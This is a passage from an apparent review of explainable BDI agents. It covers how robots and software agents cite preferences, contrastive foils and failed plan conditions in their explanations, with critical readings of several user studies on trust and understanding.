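| Pizza from a multinational chain | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

For the frozen meal, desire adds nothing, while the shortfalls of 40, 27 and 65 in the other three values add 1,600, 729 and 4,225.

Cranefield and colleagues report that the robot's best choice in this situation is the local pizza. On the printed figures it should be the frozen meal, so either a number is wrong or their program calculated something slightly different. The reported choice shows how a plausible explanation can be wrong. Desire was already above its target, so under the formula it had no influence on the decision. But pizza scores highest on desire, so a program that compared attributes without checking how much each one counted at that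 moment would explain the choice by saying "the user wanted pizza most".

Cranefield and colleagues left the use of values in explanations to future work. The coffee framework uses their idea of noting each plan's effects, but it also lets designers write in a preference without deriving it from deeper values. The explanation will read the same either way, though there may be no deeper reason to give for a preference that was written in.

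### Whether a preference is one of Malle's reasons

Winikoff and colleagues present valuings as part of Malle's account of how people explain themselves. An earlier group of designers read him differently. In 2011, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, divided the question "why did you perform this action?" into five:

- What was the action meant to achieve?
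- What makes that goal worth pursuing?
- How does the action bring the goal about?
- Why did the agent act when it did?
- Why did it choose this action over the alternatives?

Only the last question involves preferences. A man might say that he phoned a friend on his birthday because he finds a call more personal than an email. Harbers and colleagues say that Malle's scheme has no equivalent for this kind of answer. They find a closer match in a scheme for practical reasoning in which an action serves a goal and the goal promotes a value. For example, someone goes to the supermarket (action) to buy food (goal) in order to feel healthy (value).

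They disagree partly because they use different works by Malle. Harbers and colleagues cite a 1999 article and describe reasons as beliefs and goals. Winikoff and colleagues cite his 2004 book, which adds a third kind of reason, valuings, which express a good or bad feeling about an action or its result. Judged by the book, Harbers and colleagues' claim is too strong.

A valuing can be an attitude to a single thing, such as appreciating snow, whereas a preference compares two. Jo could dislike both kitchen coffee and shop coffee and still prefer one of them. Winikoff and colleagues represent a valuing as a preference over options. This is a sensible way to build a program, but the step is their own, and Malle's studies of actors and observers lend it little support because they reported no results for valuings.

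Harbers and colleagues learned from a failed design that explanations need preferences. They were building a virtual job candidate for people to practise negotiating with, and the candidate's first tree followed the stages of a negotiation. When asked why it had proposed a 40-hour week, the candidate answered that it wanted to explore each side's wishes on working hours, because it wanted to explore all wishes. The designers thought this explanation was useless and rebuilt the tree around the candidate's personal goals and preferences. The candidate then explained that it wanted to work no more than 40 hours so that it would have time to prepare for a trip around the world.

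The new explanation is better for a trainee who is learning to ask about the other side's interests. But the two versions of the candidate behaved identically and differed only in their explanations, so negotiating with it could not show whether it "wanted" to travel. A designer can program a preference into an agent and have the agent cite it, in a sense sincerely, without the preference affecting what the agent does. Harbers and colleagues also judged the improvement themselves and did not test it on users.

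Harbers's earlier method of explaining BDI agents used fixed patterns to extract reasons from the tree. One pattern gives the goal behind an action and the belief that made the action possible, as in "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room". This pattern is weak because it ignores the alternatives. Having money lets Jo go to the shop, but he may also have money on days when he goes to the kitchen.

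### Which explanations people liked

Winikoff and colleagues compared this pattern with their own explanations in a survey of 109 people recruited online. Each participant read about Jo's options and learned which coffee he got. They then ranked five explanations from most to least preferred. For participants who learned that Jo had used Ann's machine, the explanations were:

| Content | Explanation |
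|---|---|
| Valuing and belief | This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money |
| General valuing | This is the best possible coffee available |
| Specific valuing | This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop |
| Beliefs | I've no money; Ann was in her room |
| Goal and belief (Harbers's pattern) | I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room |

Overall, participants preferred the explanation that combined a valuing with a belief and the one that gave a specific valuing. The general valuing came last except among participants who had seen Jo buy from the shop. In that case it is a good explanation, because the shop's coffee is the best. This fits the objection that a bare preference tells people little, although the general valuing did mention the coffee's quality.

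The results were less uniform within the three groups of 42, 37 and 30 people. Among those who saw Jo go to the shop, the only significant differences were between the beliefs-only explanation and the other four. Explanations with valuings had their clearest advantage over those without in the smallest group, which by elimination saw him take the kitchen coffee. This makes sense because choosing bad coffee is hardest to explain without a preference. Winikoff and colleagues also conclude that valuings alone are not enough, since two groups ranked the combined explanation above the specific valuing, but that difference was not significant in any group.

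Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, report a second survey, with 74 participants. They had to imagine a phone assistant called SAM that buys them a bus ticket home without being asked, although they usually walk or cycle. They then ranked five explanations made from different combinations of four components. A statistical model of the rankings estimated how much each component changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation:

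| Component | SAM's version | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing | The bus is quicker than walking, and SAM believes speed matters most to the user | +1,002% |
| Belief | No bicycle was available, but money was | +127% |
| Desire | SAM wanted to let the user catch the bus | +72% |
| Preparatory link | SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could go by bus | −69% |

The explanation that people liked best contained valuings and beliefs but no desires or links. The two without valuings came last.

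An increase of 1,002% means that adding a valuing made the odds about eleven times as high. This figure is probably too large. Two of the five explanations differed only in whether they included valuings as well as beliefs, and the ratio between them was about 4.7 in the survey's separate estimates for whole explanations. That is still a large effect, and its direction was the same in both surveys.

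The result for links is much weaker, because only one explanation contained any. That explanation was also the longest, so people may have disliked its length instead. Winikoff and Sidorenko do not recommend dropping links on this evidence, though they note that an earlier study by Harbers and colleagues also found links unpopular. The scenario probably matters too. People already know that a bus passenger needs a ticket, so participants learned nothing from SAM's link. But an observer puzzled by the Fetch robot tucking in its arm before driving was missing the link between those two actions.

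SAM's valuing also differs from Jo's because it concerns the user's preference, not the agent's own. SAM chose the bus because it believed that speed mattered most to the user, who knows better than SAM whether that is true and can correct it. Someone watching Jo doesn't know his preferences, so the strong liking for valuings in the SAM survey may not fully apply to such observers.

Both surveys measured which explanations people liked. Participants also rated whether the explanations were believable, acceptable and comprehensible, but nobody asked them to predict what Jo would do if the shop's coffee were free, or what SAM would do on a day when a bicycle was available. Langley and colleagues proposed predicting the agent's behaviour in new situations as one test of explanations.

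Participants can also prefer an explanation that the function would not give. Those who saw Jo use Ann's machine ranked the specific valuing best on average, according to which his coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. But Jo had no money that day, so the shop was not an option, and the function would have cited his lack of money instead of comparing the shop's prices.

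## The pancake and rescue robots: answering "why that instead of this?"

The coffee agent's explanation of why it got its own staff card contains six factors. Someone who only wondered why it didn't borrow a colleague's card doesn't need most of them. In his 2026 paper, Winikoff shortens the answer by using the alternative the observer had in mind. He then tests the shorter answers on people who read about two imaginary robots, one that makes pancakes and one that flies search-and-rescue missions.

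### Why the alternative matters

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller's review of philosophy and psychology for computer scientists, argues that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of some alternative, called the foil, even if they never mention it. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would have been a reason to do that too.

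The foil also determines whether the answer has to mention a preference. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank water. Thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose water over tea. "Because he hates tea" explains that choice, though not why he drank anything at all. An observer who wants to learn Elmo's tastes therefore has to ask why he chose water over tea.

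Contrastive questions should also be easier to answer. Miller borrows an argument from the philosopher Peter Lipton and applies it to a program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. Pointing to the six legs is enough to explain why the program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider". A complete explanation of the label "beetle" would also have to cover the eyes, the wings and the missing sting.

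Miller reports that the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber do not accept that all why-questions are contrastive. They think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and want to hear how it came about. They also distinguish contrasts that are easy to miss in Miller's formula of "P rather than Q". Someone may ask why the delivery robot took the long corridor while another robot took the short one, or why it took the long corridor today and the short one yesterday. Both questions compare two things that happened, and the answers could reveal a lot about a robot's preferences. Winikoff's method does not cover these questions, since its foil is always something the agent did not do.

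Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected some direct evidence on what people ask. They showed 15 people three animated plans, in which a family crossed a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivered packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants wrote down every question that occurred to them, and the researchers classed 151 of the 168 questions (89.9%) as contrastive:

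| What the question compared | Number |
|---|---|
| Using an action and not using it | 75 |
| Using one action and using another | 35 |
| Leaving an action out and including it | 17 |
| Different times or orders for an action | 24 |

Half of the contrastive questions are in the first row, where a plain "why did it do that?" would presumably be counted. The study clearly shows that people ask about particular decisions, but it is weaker evidence that they usually have a particular alternative in mind, because only 35 questions compared one action with another.

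### The foil as a filter

To decide which factors an answer to "why X instead of F?" can leave out, Winikoff has the explanation function look at where X and F sit in the goal-plan tree. Some goals lie above both of them. The lowest of these is their *closest common ancestor*, the point at which the way to X and the way to F divide. The function then treats each kind of factor as follows:

- **Desires.** It drops every goal that lies above both X and F. The agent's wish for kitchen coffee cannot explain whose card it used, because either card would have served.
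- **Conditions that held.** It drops the conditions on those shared goals for the same reason. It keeps the conditions on X itself and on the goals that lie above X alone.
- **Preconditions of earlier actions.** It drops all of these. Winikoff appeals here to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation: someone who asks "why X and not F?" implies that X was the first thing to surprise her, so she has no quarrel with what came before.
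- **Failed conditions and valuings.** These concern the options that the agent passed over at a choice. The function keeps them for choices that lie above X alone and for the closest common ancestor, and drops them for choices higher up.

The closest common ancestor needs this special treatment because it also lies above both actions, so a filter that removed everything they share would remove the choice that separated X from F.

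In symbols, let $\mathrm{anc}(X)$ be the set of goals above X, and $c$ the closest common ancestor. Desires and conditions that held come from

$$\mathrm{anc}(X) \setminus \mathrm{anc}(F),$$

together with the conditions on X itself. Failed conditions and valuings come from

$$\big(\mathrm{anc}(X) \setminus \mathrm{anc}(F)\big) \cup \{c\}.$$

In the coffee example, the observer asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's. The closest common ancestor is the goal of getting a staff card, and the six factors shrink to two:

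| Factor in the full answer | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | No | The goal lies above both cards |
| A staff card was available | No | This is a condition on the same shared goal |
| Ann was not in her office | No | It belongs to the choice of coffee, higher up |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | It belongs to the choice of coffee, higher up |
| It had its own card | Yes | This is a condition on the action itself |
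| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes | It belongs to the closest common ancestor |

This is about the most favourable foil in the example, because the two cards are so close together in the tree. Suppose the observer instead asks why the agent got its card rather than setting off for the shop. The closest common ancestor is then the top goal of getting coffee, which has nothing above it for the filter to remove, so she gets all six factors. These include Ann's absence and the agent's preference for its own card, neither of which has anything to do with the shop. The definition keeps the agent's reasons for passing over every option at a choice, even though the observer asked about only one.

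That is unfortunate, because someone puzzled by the bad coffee will ask about the shop, not the card. A filter also cannot add information, so a preference for kitchen coffee has no stated reasons unless the designers have recorded quality, cost and distance in the tree.

Explanations can also leave out preferences when a designer gives the options a fixed order. Suppose an agent tries the office, then the shop, then the kitchen. Ann is out and the agent has money, so it goes to the shop. Someone asks why it did not go to the kitchen instead. For ordered choices, the filter keeps only the failed conditions of options from the foil up to the chosen one, and the kitchen comes after the shop. So the answer contains no failed condition and, as always for an ordered choice, no valuing. The agent explains that it had money and wanted shop coffee. Both are true, but the observer also needs to know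 that the agent tries the shop before the kitchen, which is the closest thing this agent has to a preference between them.

### Foils that the observer does not state

If the observer only asks "why X?", the function has to identify what she might be comparing X with. Winikoff defines a *valid foil* as, roughly, an action that the agent did not do but could have done in place of X. Checking this fully would require searching everything the agent might have done, so he uses a simpler test on the tree. X and the foil F must lie under different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option.

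When the agent gets its own card, three foils are valid: getting a colleague's card, walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop. Walking to Ann's office counts even though she was out, because the test ignores whether an option's condition held. So a valid foil may be an option that wasn't available, and the reason against it may be a fact about the world, such as Ann being out.

The function computes the contrastive answer for each valid foil and combines them. With $E(X/F)$ for the answer to "why X instead of F?" and $\mathrm{vf}(X)$ for the set of valid foils, the answer when nobody has stated a foil is

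$$E(X/?) = \bigcup_{F \in \mathrm{vf}(X)} E(X/F).$$

A factor therefore stays in if it matters for at least one valid foil. This cautious rule keeps the factor the observer wanted as long as her foil is in the set. But it can undo the filter completely. The answer about the shop already contains all six factors, so the answer to "why did you get your own card?" goes back to six. Lipton anticipated this difficulty. According to Miller, he found that reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?" amounts to asking for all the causes of P. Winikoff's rule does a little better for actions late in a plan, because it always omits the preconditions of earlier actions.

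The requirement that X be a first action has a stranger result. Walking to the kitchen comes after getting the card, so it cannot be the first action of the kitchen option, and the only choice above it is the choice of coffee. Walking to the kitchen therefore has no valid foils. Combining the answers for no foils gives an empty answer, so by the printed definition an observer who asks "why did you go to the kitchen?" receives no reasons. A programmer could easily fix this by returning the full answer when there are no foils.

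Grice's maxims explain why Winikoff did not design for this case. An observer who expected the agent to go to the shop should have been surprised when it got out a staff card, and should have asked then. But this reasoning assumes that she saw it get out the card and knew the card is needed only for the kitchen. The person by the lift who sees a robot turn into the long corridor does not know what it did five minutes earlier, and the first action that surprises her may come long after the choice that explains it.

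### How much shorter the answers are

Winikoff measured the saving on 1,000 random trees. He modelled their size on an existing goal-plan tree for making pancakes, which has 22 points, 14 of them actions. Each random tree had at least 20 points, at most five levels and at most five branches below any point. For every action in every tree, the program generated a trace that included it, then compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

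Once full answers exceed ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answers stays roughly constant. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics. Winikoff concludes that the method scales to larger agents.

The levelling-off comes partly from how he built the trees. With five levels that alternate between choices and sequences, an action has at most two choices above it, and each choice has at most five options. That limits how many factors the choices can contribute, so a very long full answer must consist largely of preconditions of earlier actions, all of which the filter drops. A deeper tree with more choices could still produce long contrastive answers when the foil is far away. The test also gave the function a foil every time, so it did not measure the combined answer for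 an unstated foil, which can never be shorter than the answer for any single foil.

### The study with two robots

For the human study, Winikoff recruited people online and randomly divided them into three groups. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and the third read none. Everyone read the same six scenarios, three about the pancake robot and three about the rescue drone. They rated their trust in each robot and judged whether it had done what it should. At the end, all three groups saw both explanations for each scenario side by side and chose between them.

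| Robot's action | Factors in the full answer | Contrastive answer | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Takes the ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive (p = 0.002) |
| 2. Mixes the batter by hand | 3 | It has no mixer | Contrastive (p < 0.001) |
| 3. Flips the pancake with a spatula | 4 | It has a spatula | Full (p = 0.004) |
| 4. Flies towards a charging station | 4 | It was not at the charging station | Full (p < 0.001) |
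| 5. Gives supplies to a rescuer | 7 | It is with the rescuer and holds the supplies, which are still undelivered | No clear preference |
| 6. Flies towards the depot | 7 | It is not holding the supplies and is not at the depot | No clear preference; opinions were split |

The study produced 161 responses. Winikoff removed 30 people who failed at least one attention check, for example by agreeing that autonomous systems should be made of cheese. He removed another 27 because their answers to a short question about trust did not match their answers to a longer questionnaire, which left 104. The reported averages are consistent with groups of 34 and 35 people.

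Removing those 27 people is a little worrying, because trust was also one of the study's main outcomes. The short question came after every scenario and the long questionnaire only after the third. Someone whose trust rose or fell during the study could answer both honestly and still look inconsistent.

People who read contrastive explanations trusted the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and the rescue drone (p = 0.042) more than people who read full explanations did. The size of the difference is unclear because the paper gives two different sets of medians for the full explanations. The drone result is weaker, and a mistake in the study materials may have contributed to it. In scenarios 5 and 6, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but its full explanation cited a task to guide the rescuer. The contrastive explanations happened to leave that factor out.

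The two kinds of explanation differed little on most other measures. Participants did not rate contrastive explanations as better in quality, or closer to the right level of detail, in any scenario. With contrastive explanations, they reported understanding the decision better only in scenario 2 (p = 0.041), and one such result in six tests could easily be chance. They were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in scenarios 1 and 2 (p = 0.005 and 0.040).

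### When an explanation lowers confidence

Neither group that read explanations trusted the robots significantly more than the group that read none, although Winikoff had expected any explanation to be better than none. In scenarios 3 and 4, people who read the full explanation were less sure that the robot had done the right thing than people who were told only what it did (p = 0.010 and 0.012). The contrastive explanations did not significantly lower this confidence.

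In both those scenarios, participants who saw the two explanations side by side preferred the full one, which was also the one that made people doubt the robot. This matters for the surveys about Jo's coffee and the bus ticket, which mainly measured what people liked.

Winikoff suggests that explanations reduce confidence when they are too long or complicated. Length cannot be the only cause, because the full explanations in scenarios 3 and 4 have only four factors each, while those in scenarios 5 and 6 have seven and did not measurably reduce confidence. He also mentions a study of a health app for children with diabetes, in which Frank Kaptein and colleagues found that explanations made users less likely to follow the app's advice. Kaptein's group speculated that the explanations put users off by telling them things they already knew. That would fit scenario 3, where the description already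 stated that the pancake was ready and that the robot had a spatula, and the explanation added only that the robot wanted to cook and make pancakes. But the explanations in scenarios 1 and 2 were just as redundant.

In scenario 4, people's doubts could also be a sign that they were thinking harder about the decision. The drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer but flew to a charging station. Its full explanation reminds readers that its goal is to support rescue operations, which might have led some of them to check the decision against that goal and wonder why the drone wasn't pursuing it. The study's results don't show whether this happened or people were just confused.

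### Whether more trust is better trust

Both robots behaved sensibly in all six scenarios, so anything that raised trust counted as a success, even an explanation that would have raised it just as much if the robot had been making a mistake. Winikoff describes the aim as *appropriate* trust, which people should withdraw from a robot that makes mistakes. To test for that, some of the scenarios would have to contain mistakes. People's general attitudes probably also affected how much they trusted the robots, since those who trusted technology more also trusted both robots more (correlations of 0.52 and 0.38).

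Participants also rated the statement "I understand how the autonomous system made this decision", and the trust questionnaire asked them whether the robot's actions were very predictable, but they never had to predict an action. A person who reads "because I do not have a mixer" may well feel that she understands the robot, and she may be right, but the only evidence is her own rating.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, avoided both problems in a larger experiment with 628 people. The participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. They did five of these tasks alone, then 14 with advice from a simulated AI system (one group had no advice), and then five more alone. The system gave the wrong advice in about three cases out of ten, so the researchers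 could also measure how often people followed bad advice. Their main measure of learning was the score on the last five tasks, adjusted for the score on the first five:

| Advice during the middle tasks | Share correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Explanation of the recommended exercise only | 0.39 |
| Contrast with a random foil | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 0.43 |
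| Contrast with a predicted foil | 0.47 |

People learned more when an explanation contrasted the recommendation with a predicted foil than when it covered the recommendation alone (p = 0.02). This is better evidence for contrastive explanations than a trust rating would be, because participants had to use what they had learned. However, it shows only that they became better at choosing exercises, not that they became better at understanding or predicting the adviser.

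The way the system chose its foils is relevant to an agent that has to guess what its observer expected. Buçinca and colleagues gave each exercise a list of scores $g(x, y)$ for how well exercise $y$ suited character $x$ in intensity, goals and preferences. From the choices of an expert they learned a set of weights $w_e$, which say how much each item on the list matters, and from the choices of ordinary people they learned another set, $w_h$. The foil was the exercise that scored highest under $w_h$, leaving out the one the system recommended. The system then compared the two exercises by the expert's standard:

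$$\Delta = w_e \circ g(x, y_{\text{fact}}) - w_e \circ g(x, y_{\text{foil}})$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies the lists item by item. Positive entries in $\Delta$ show where the recommended exercise is better, and negative entries show where the foil is better. A language model turned these differences into a short text. Unlike Winikoff's filter, which can reduce an explanation to "I preferred it", this method always states where one option is better than the other, including where the foil is better.

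Choosing the right foil mattered less than one might expect. The predicted foil's advantage over a random one was only marginally significant. Each person's own first choice should have been the ideal foil, but it worked no better than the predicted one and did not significantly beat an explanation without a contrast. People also felt less competent and less autonomous when they had to commit to a choice before hearing the advice.

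### The pancake that the robot did not throw

In scenario 3, a wrong foil seems to have done more damage. The pancake robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation is "I did this because I have a spatula". The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it. Both methods require the first side to be ready, so the filter dropped that factor. Winikoff suggests that participants preferred the full explanation because they had not thought of throwing. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake now, and not a minute later, would need to know that the first side was ready, which the filtered explanation left out.

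Scenario 4 looks like an even clearer case, although Winikoff does not discuss it in these terms. The drone's contrastive explanation is that it flew towards the station "instead of charging the battery" because it had not reached the station yet. The drone had just agreed to guide a rescuer, so most people would surely have wondered why it wasn't guiding him. It wasn't because its battery was low. But a low battery is a reason both to charge and to fly to the charger, so the filter dropped it too. The preference for the full explanation was also strongest in this scenario.

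Krarup and colleagues retell a story from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel in which the bank robber Willie Sutton gives an answer of the same kind. When someone asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he said that was where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Sutton's listener can spot the mismatch at once because everyone knows that not robbing banks is an option. The readers of scenario 3 lacked that kind of knowledge, because neither the explanation nor the description of the robot mentioned throwing.

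Winikoff advises letting the user state the foil. That works for a programmer who knows the tree. An observer who does not know that the robot can throw pancakes cannot ask why it didn't throw one. If she asks why it did not wait, the tree may contain no plan for waiting to compare with the flip. The agent could predict a foil, as Buçinca and colleagues do, but they first had to collect many people's choices on the same task. Miller suggests that a system might infer the foil from what would be normal in the situation, or from an observer's gaze and gestures.

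Krarup and colleagues take a different approach for robots that plan. Their system turns the observer's question into a constraint, such as "use this action", and makes a new plan that obeys it. It then shows the new plan next to the original so that she can see what her suggestion would change. If the new plan is better, they think the system should report that. To ask her question, the observer needs to know the names of the robot's possible actions, but not at which choice the robot rejected her suggestion, or whether it considered it at all.

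For a robot with a fixed tree, the easiest improvement is to state the foil in the answer, as in "I used the spatula instead of throwing the pancake, because I had one." This answer may still miss the point of the question, but the observer can see when it does and ask again. She also learns that this robot has a plan for throwing pancakes.

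## The drinks robot: answering "why was it not done?"

The pancake robot's observers could not ask why it didn't throw the pancake, because nobody had told them it could. But observers often have a particular action in mind and want to know why the agent didn't do it. Davies and Esfandiari give the example of a household robot whose owner asks for a beer. The robot drives to the fridge, but then orders five beers online instead of bringing one back. Their method, Ex-Plan, explains this by identifying what stopped the robot from taking a beer out of the fridge.

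### What stopped the robot

The robot has five plans for getting its owner a beer, which appear in its program in this order:

| Plan | Conditions | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take | It has no beer, it is at the fridge, and the fridge contains beer | Opens the fridge and takes a beer |
| 2. Go to the fridge | It is not at the fridge | Moves towards the fridge |
| 3. Order | It is at the fridge, and the fridge contains no beer | Orders five beers |
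| 4. Carry | It has a beer and is not with its owner | Moves towards its owner |
| 5. Deliver | It has a beer and is with its owner | Hands over the beer |

After taking a beer or moving, the robot returns to the same goal and chooses a plan again.

Ex-Plan needs the program, a log of the robot's beliefs and plan selections, and a question that names both the fact and the foil. It then takes four steps:

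1. It finds the plan that led to the fact. The robot ordered beer as part of plan 3.
2. It finds a plan whose steps include the foil. Only plan 1 takes a beer from the fridge. If several plans did, Ex-Plan would choose the one whose preconditions were most similar to those of the plan that ran, on the assumption that the observer has the closest alternative in mind.
3. It subtracts the preconditions of the plan that ran from those of the foil's plan. A plan's preconditions are its conditions together with the event that triggers it, which here is the goal of getting the owner a beer.
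4. For each precondition that is left, it searches the log backwards from the moment the robot selected plan 3 and looks for the last event that made the precondition false.

With $\pi_R$ for the plan that ran and $\pi_F$ for the foil's plan, the third step is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Pre}(\pi_F) \setminus \mathrm{Pre}(\pi_R).$$

According to the log, the robot initially believed there was beer in the fridge. It dropped this belief in the eighth cycle of its program, just as it reached the fridge, and selected plan 3 in the same cycle. So it ordered beer because it found the fridge empty when it got there. Winikoff's filter would also give the empty fridge as the reason, but not when the robot found out. The timing matters to an owner who remembers seeing a bottle in the fridge, because it shows that the robot was not relying on old information.

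Davies and Esfandiari report that the subtraction leaves a single condition, that the fridge contains beer. By their formula, it leaves two:

$$\Delta = \{\text{the robot has no beer},\ \text{the fridge contains beer}\}.$$

Plan 1 requires the robot to have no beer in hand, a condition that plan 3 does not mention. The robot had no beer, so the condition held and did not block plan 1. The slip does not affect the final answer, because the fourth step finds no event that made the condition false and therefore drops the condition.

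The fourth step could also drop the real reason. Suppose the fridge had been empty ever since someone first switched the robot on, so the robot never believed there was beer in it. The log would then contain no event that ended this belief, and the search would find nothing, just as it does for a condition that held all along. An easy fix would be for Ex-Plan to work out from the log which conditions were false when the robot chose, and then look for the events that made them false.

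### A failed condition can hide a choice

Davies and Esfandiari also tested Ex-Plan on a cleaning robot and a self-driving car. The cleaning robot skips the dining room and cleans the kitchen instead. It could have cleaned the dining room only if that room had been next on its list and free of heavy foot traffic. Ex-Plan finds an event for each condition. The robot learned that the dining room was crowded, and it stopped listing the dining room as next. It changed the list because of the crowd, so the two events amount to one reason.

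The car turns left at a junction where it usually turns right. The only condition specific to its plan for turning right is that the car's current choice of route at the junction is "right". Ex-Plan therefore explains that the car had dropped "right" as its choice of route. This is true, but a passenger learns little from it beyond the fact that the car turned left. The car had decided earlier, when a report of heavy traffic made it reconsider its route. A preference could well have influenced that decision, for example if the car would rather drive further than sit in a queue. But the explanation looks just like the one about the empty fridge, so a passenger might conclude that the car could not have turned right.

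### When nothing stopped it

Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge a more basic limit. If the foil's plan was also available, the log is not enough to explain why the agent preferred the other plan unless it includes the reason, such as a priority or the order of the plans. This problem does not arise in their three tests, because a condition of the foil had failed in each.

In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues address this case directly. Their framework explains an agent's actions from a time-stamped log, which lets it distinguish between repeated uses of the same action. As with the coffee agent, the explanation includes a valuing when the agent preferred the chosen plan to another available one. They do not specify where the preference comes from, but mention the order of the plans in the program as one possible source.

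They are stricter when they apply the framework to Jason, a widely used platform for BDI agents. A Jason agent takes the first usable plan in written order, so the explanation for every choice cites the failed conditions of earlier plans, as Winikoff's method does for ordered choices. The explanation includes a valuing only if someone has supplied extra information about preferences.

The drinks robot shows why this caution is sensible. Suppose its program runs under Jason's rule, and the robot has taken a beer and started towards its owner. Plan 2 is available because the robot is no longer at the fridge, and so is plan 4, which would carry the beer to the owner. Plan 2 comes first, so the robot goes back to the fridge.

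The five plans form ten pairs. In six of these, the two plans can never be available together, so their order makes no difference. In the other four, both plans are available when the robot is already holding a beer, and the plan that comes first is the wrong one. The robot goes back to the fridge or orders more beer instead of bringing its owner the one it has. An owner sitting anywhere but beside the fridge would never get a drink. Davies and Esfandiari's example ends when the robot orders beer, so the problem doesn't arise there.

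When the owner asks why the robot went back to the fridge instead of coming to her, the answer "I preferred going to the fridge" would present a programming mistake as a preference. Ex-Plan would find nothing that blocked the foil. The Jason version of AgentSpeaX would give the failed condition of plan 1 but leave out plan 4, because it comes later in the list. To repair the robot, a programmer needs to know that both plans were available and the wrong one came first, but neither system would show this.

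### Whether written order is a preference

The written order of an agent's plans can reasonably be called a preference. It ranks one option above another and determines what the agent does whenever both are available, so an observer who knows the order can predict the choice. Dennis and Oren (2021) adopt this view in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*. In the small programming language they use, an agent by definition prefers an earlier plan to a later one.

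But the order in which plans are written usually predicts much less about an agent's behaviour than a preference does. If a delivery robot takes the long corridor because it prefers quiet, we can expect it to avoid noisy places on other errands too, and to change its route when the long corridor becomes noisy. If it takes the long corridor only because that plan comes first, we have no reason to expect either.

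The order can also reflect a choice by the programmer. Dennis and Oren describe a robot that inspects a site such as a nuclear waste store. Its program lists the plan for inspecting the barrels before the plan for inspecting the walls, so when both inspections are due, it starts with the barrels. If the programmer put the barrels first because a leak would be dangerous, the order expresses a real preference, and it hardly matters whether we call it the robot's or the programmer's. But as with the delivery robot's corridors, she may just have happened to write that plan first, and a log can't show whether she had a reason. Someone would have to ask her, unless she had explained the order in a comment in the program.

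Gwendolen, the agent language used in *The “Why did you do that?” Button* by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, has the same problem as Jason. By default, it also takes the first available plan in written order. The paper's log records all the plans that were available at each choice, as well as the one the agent selected. An explanation system with such a log could at least answer "both were possible, and this plan comes first in my program". That would be true whatever the programmer had in mind, and an observer who wanted to know more would know to ask the programmer.

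AgentSpeaX contains an example of how easily a preference gets into an explanation. To illustrate the kinds of reasons an agent can give, Winikoff and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that picks up rubbish partly because it preferred taking the rubbish to the bin over exploring further. They later run their prototype on a similar robot, and the resulting explanation contains no preference. That robot moves to the next location only if there is no rubbish where it is. There was rubbish, so it could not move on and had no alternatives to choose between.

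### Supplying the preference

A programmer can write an agent's preferences into its program separately from the order of its plans. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues do this in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* for an agent that has to get to work. It can walk, share a ride, drive or take public transport. They record how fast, expensive and sustainable each option is, and write rules that determine which of two options the agent prefers. Each plan also has the condition that the agent prefers no other available plan to it. The order of the plans then matters only when several available plans meet this condition.

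This gives an explanation system a real preference to report, but the preference is now expressed as a condition. If the agent drives because it prefers driving to the train, the train's plan fails its condition of being among the best options. A system that merely lists failed conditions would treat this failure the same way as an empty fridge. Ex-Plan might not find it at all, because the agent works out the best option afresh from its rules each time, and the log may contain no event marking when the train stopped being the best. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that their method has trouble with conditions that an agent derives from rules.

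### Rules the agent could have broken

An agent may also leave something undone because a norm forbids it. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) describes a robot that goes shopping for a person who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot has a rule to buy everything the person wants, but it can afford only one item. It could take the other without paying, but it also has a stronger rule against stealing.

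If the robot comes home with only the glasses, the person can ask why it didn't buy the watch. The answer is that it did not have enough money for both. She can also ask why it didn't take the watch without paying. This question reveals more, because the robot was able to steal the watch. The answer that stealing is against its rules shows that it ranks honesty above giving her everything she wants. Neither answer explains why it bought the glasses and not the watch, since under its rules both are things to buy.

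Following a norm reveals an agent's ranking only if the agent could have broken the norm. Some designers of BDI agents enforce a prohibition by removing the forbidden plans. A robot built this way never weighs the watch against the rule, so its honesty reflects its designer's priorities rather than any ranking of its own.

Even when an agent can break a norm, it may obey for different reasons. The commuting agent of Winikoff and colleagues has to buy a ticket if it takes public transport, or risk a fine. The ticket costs 1 unit, and the fine counts as 1.5 once the agent has allowed for the chance of getting caught. The agent multiplies the price of the ticket by a factor $a$, which is low if it values contributing to the public good. It therefore buys a ticket when

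$$a \times 1 < 1.5.$$

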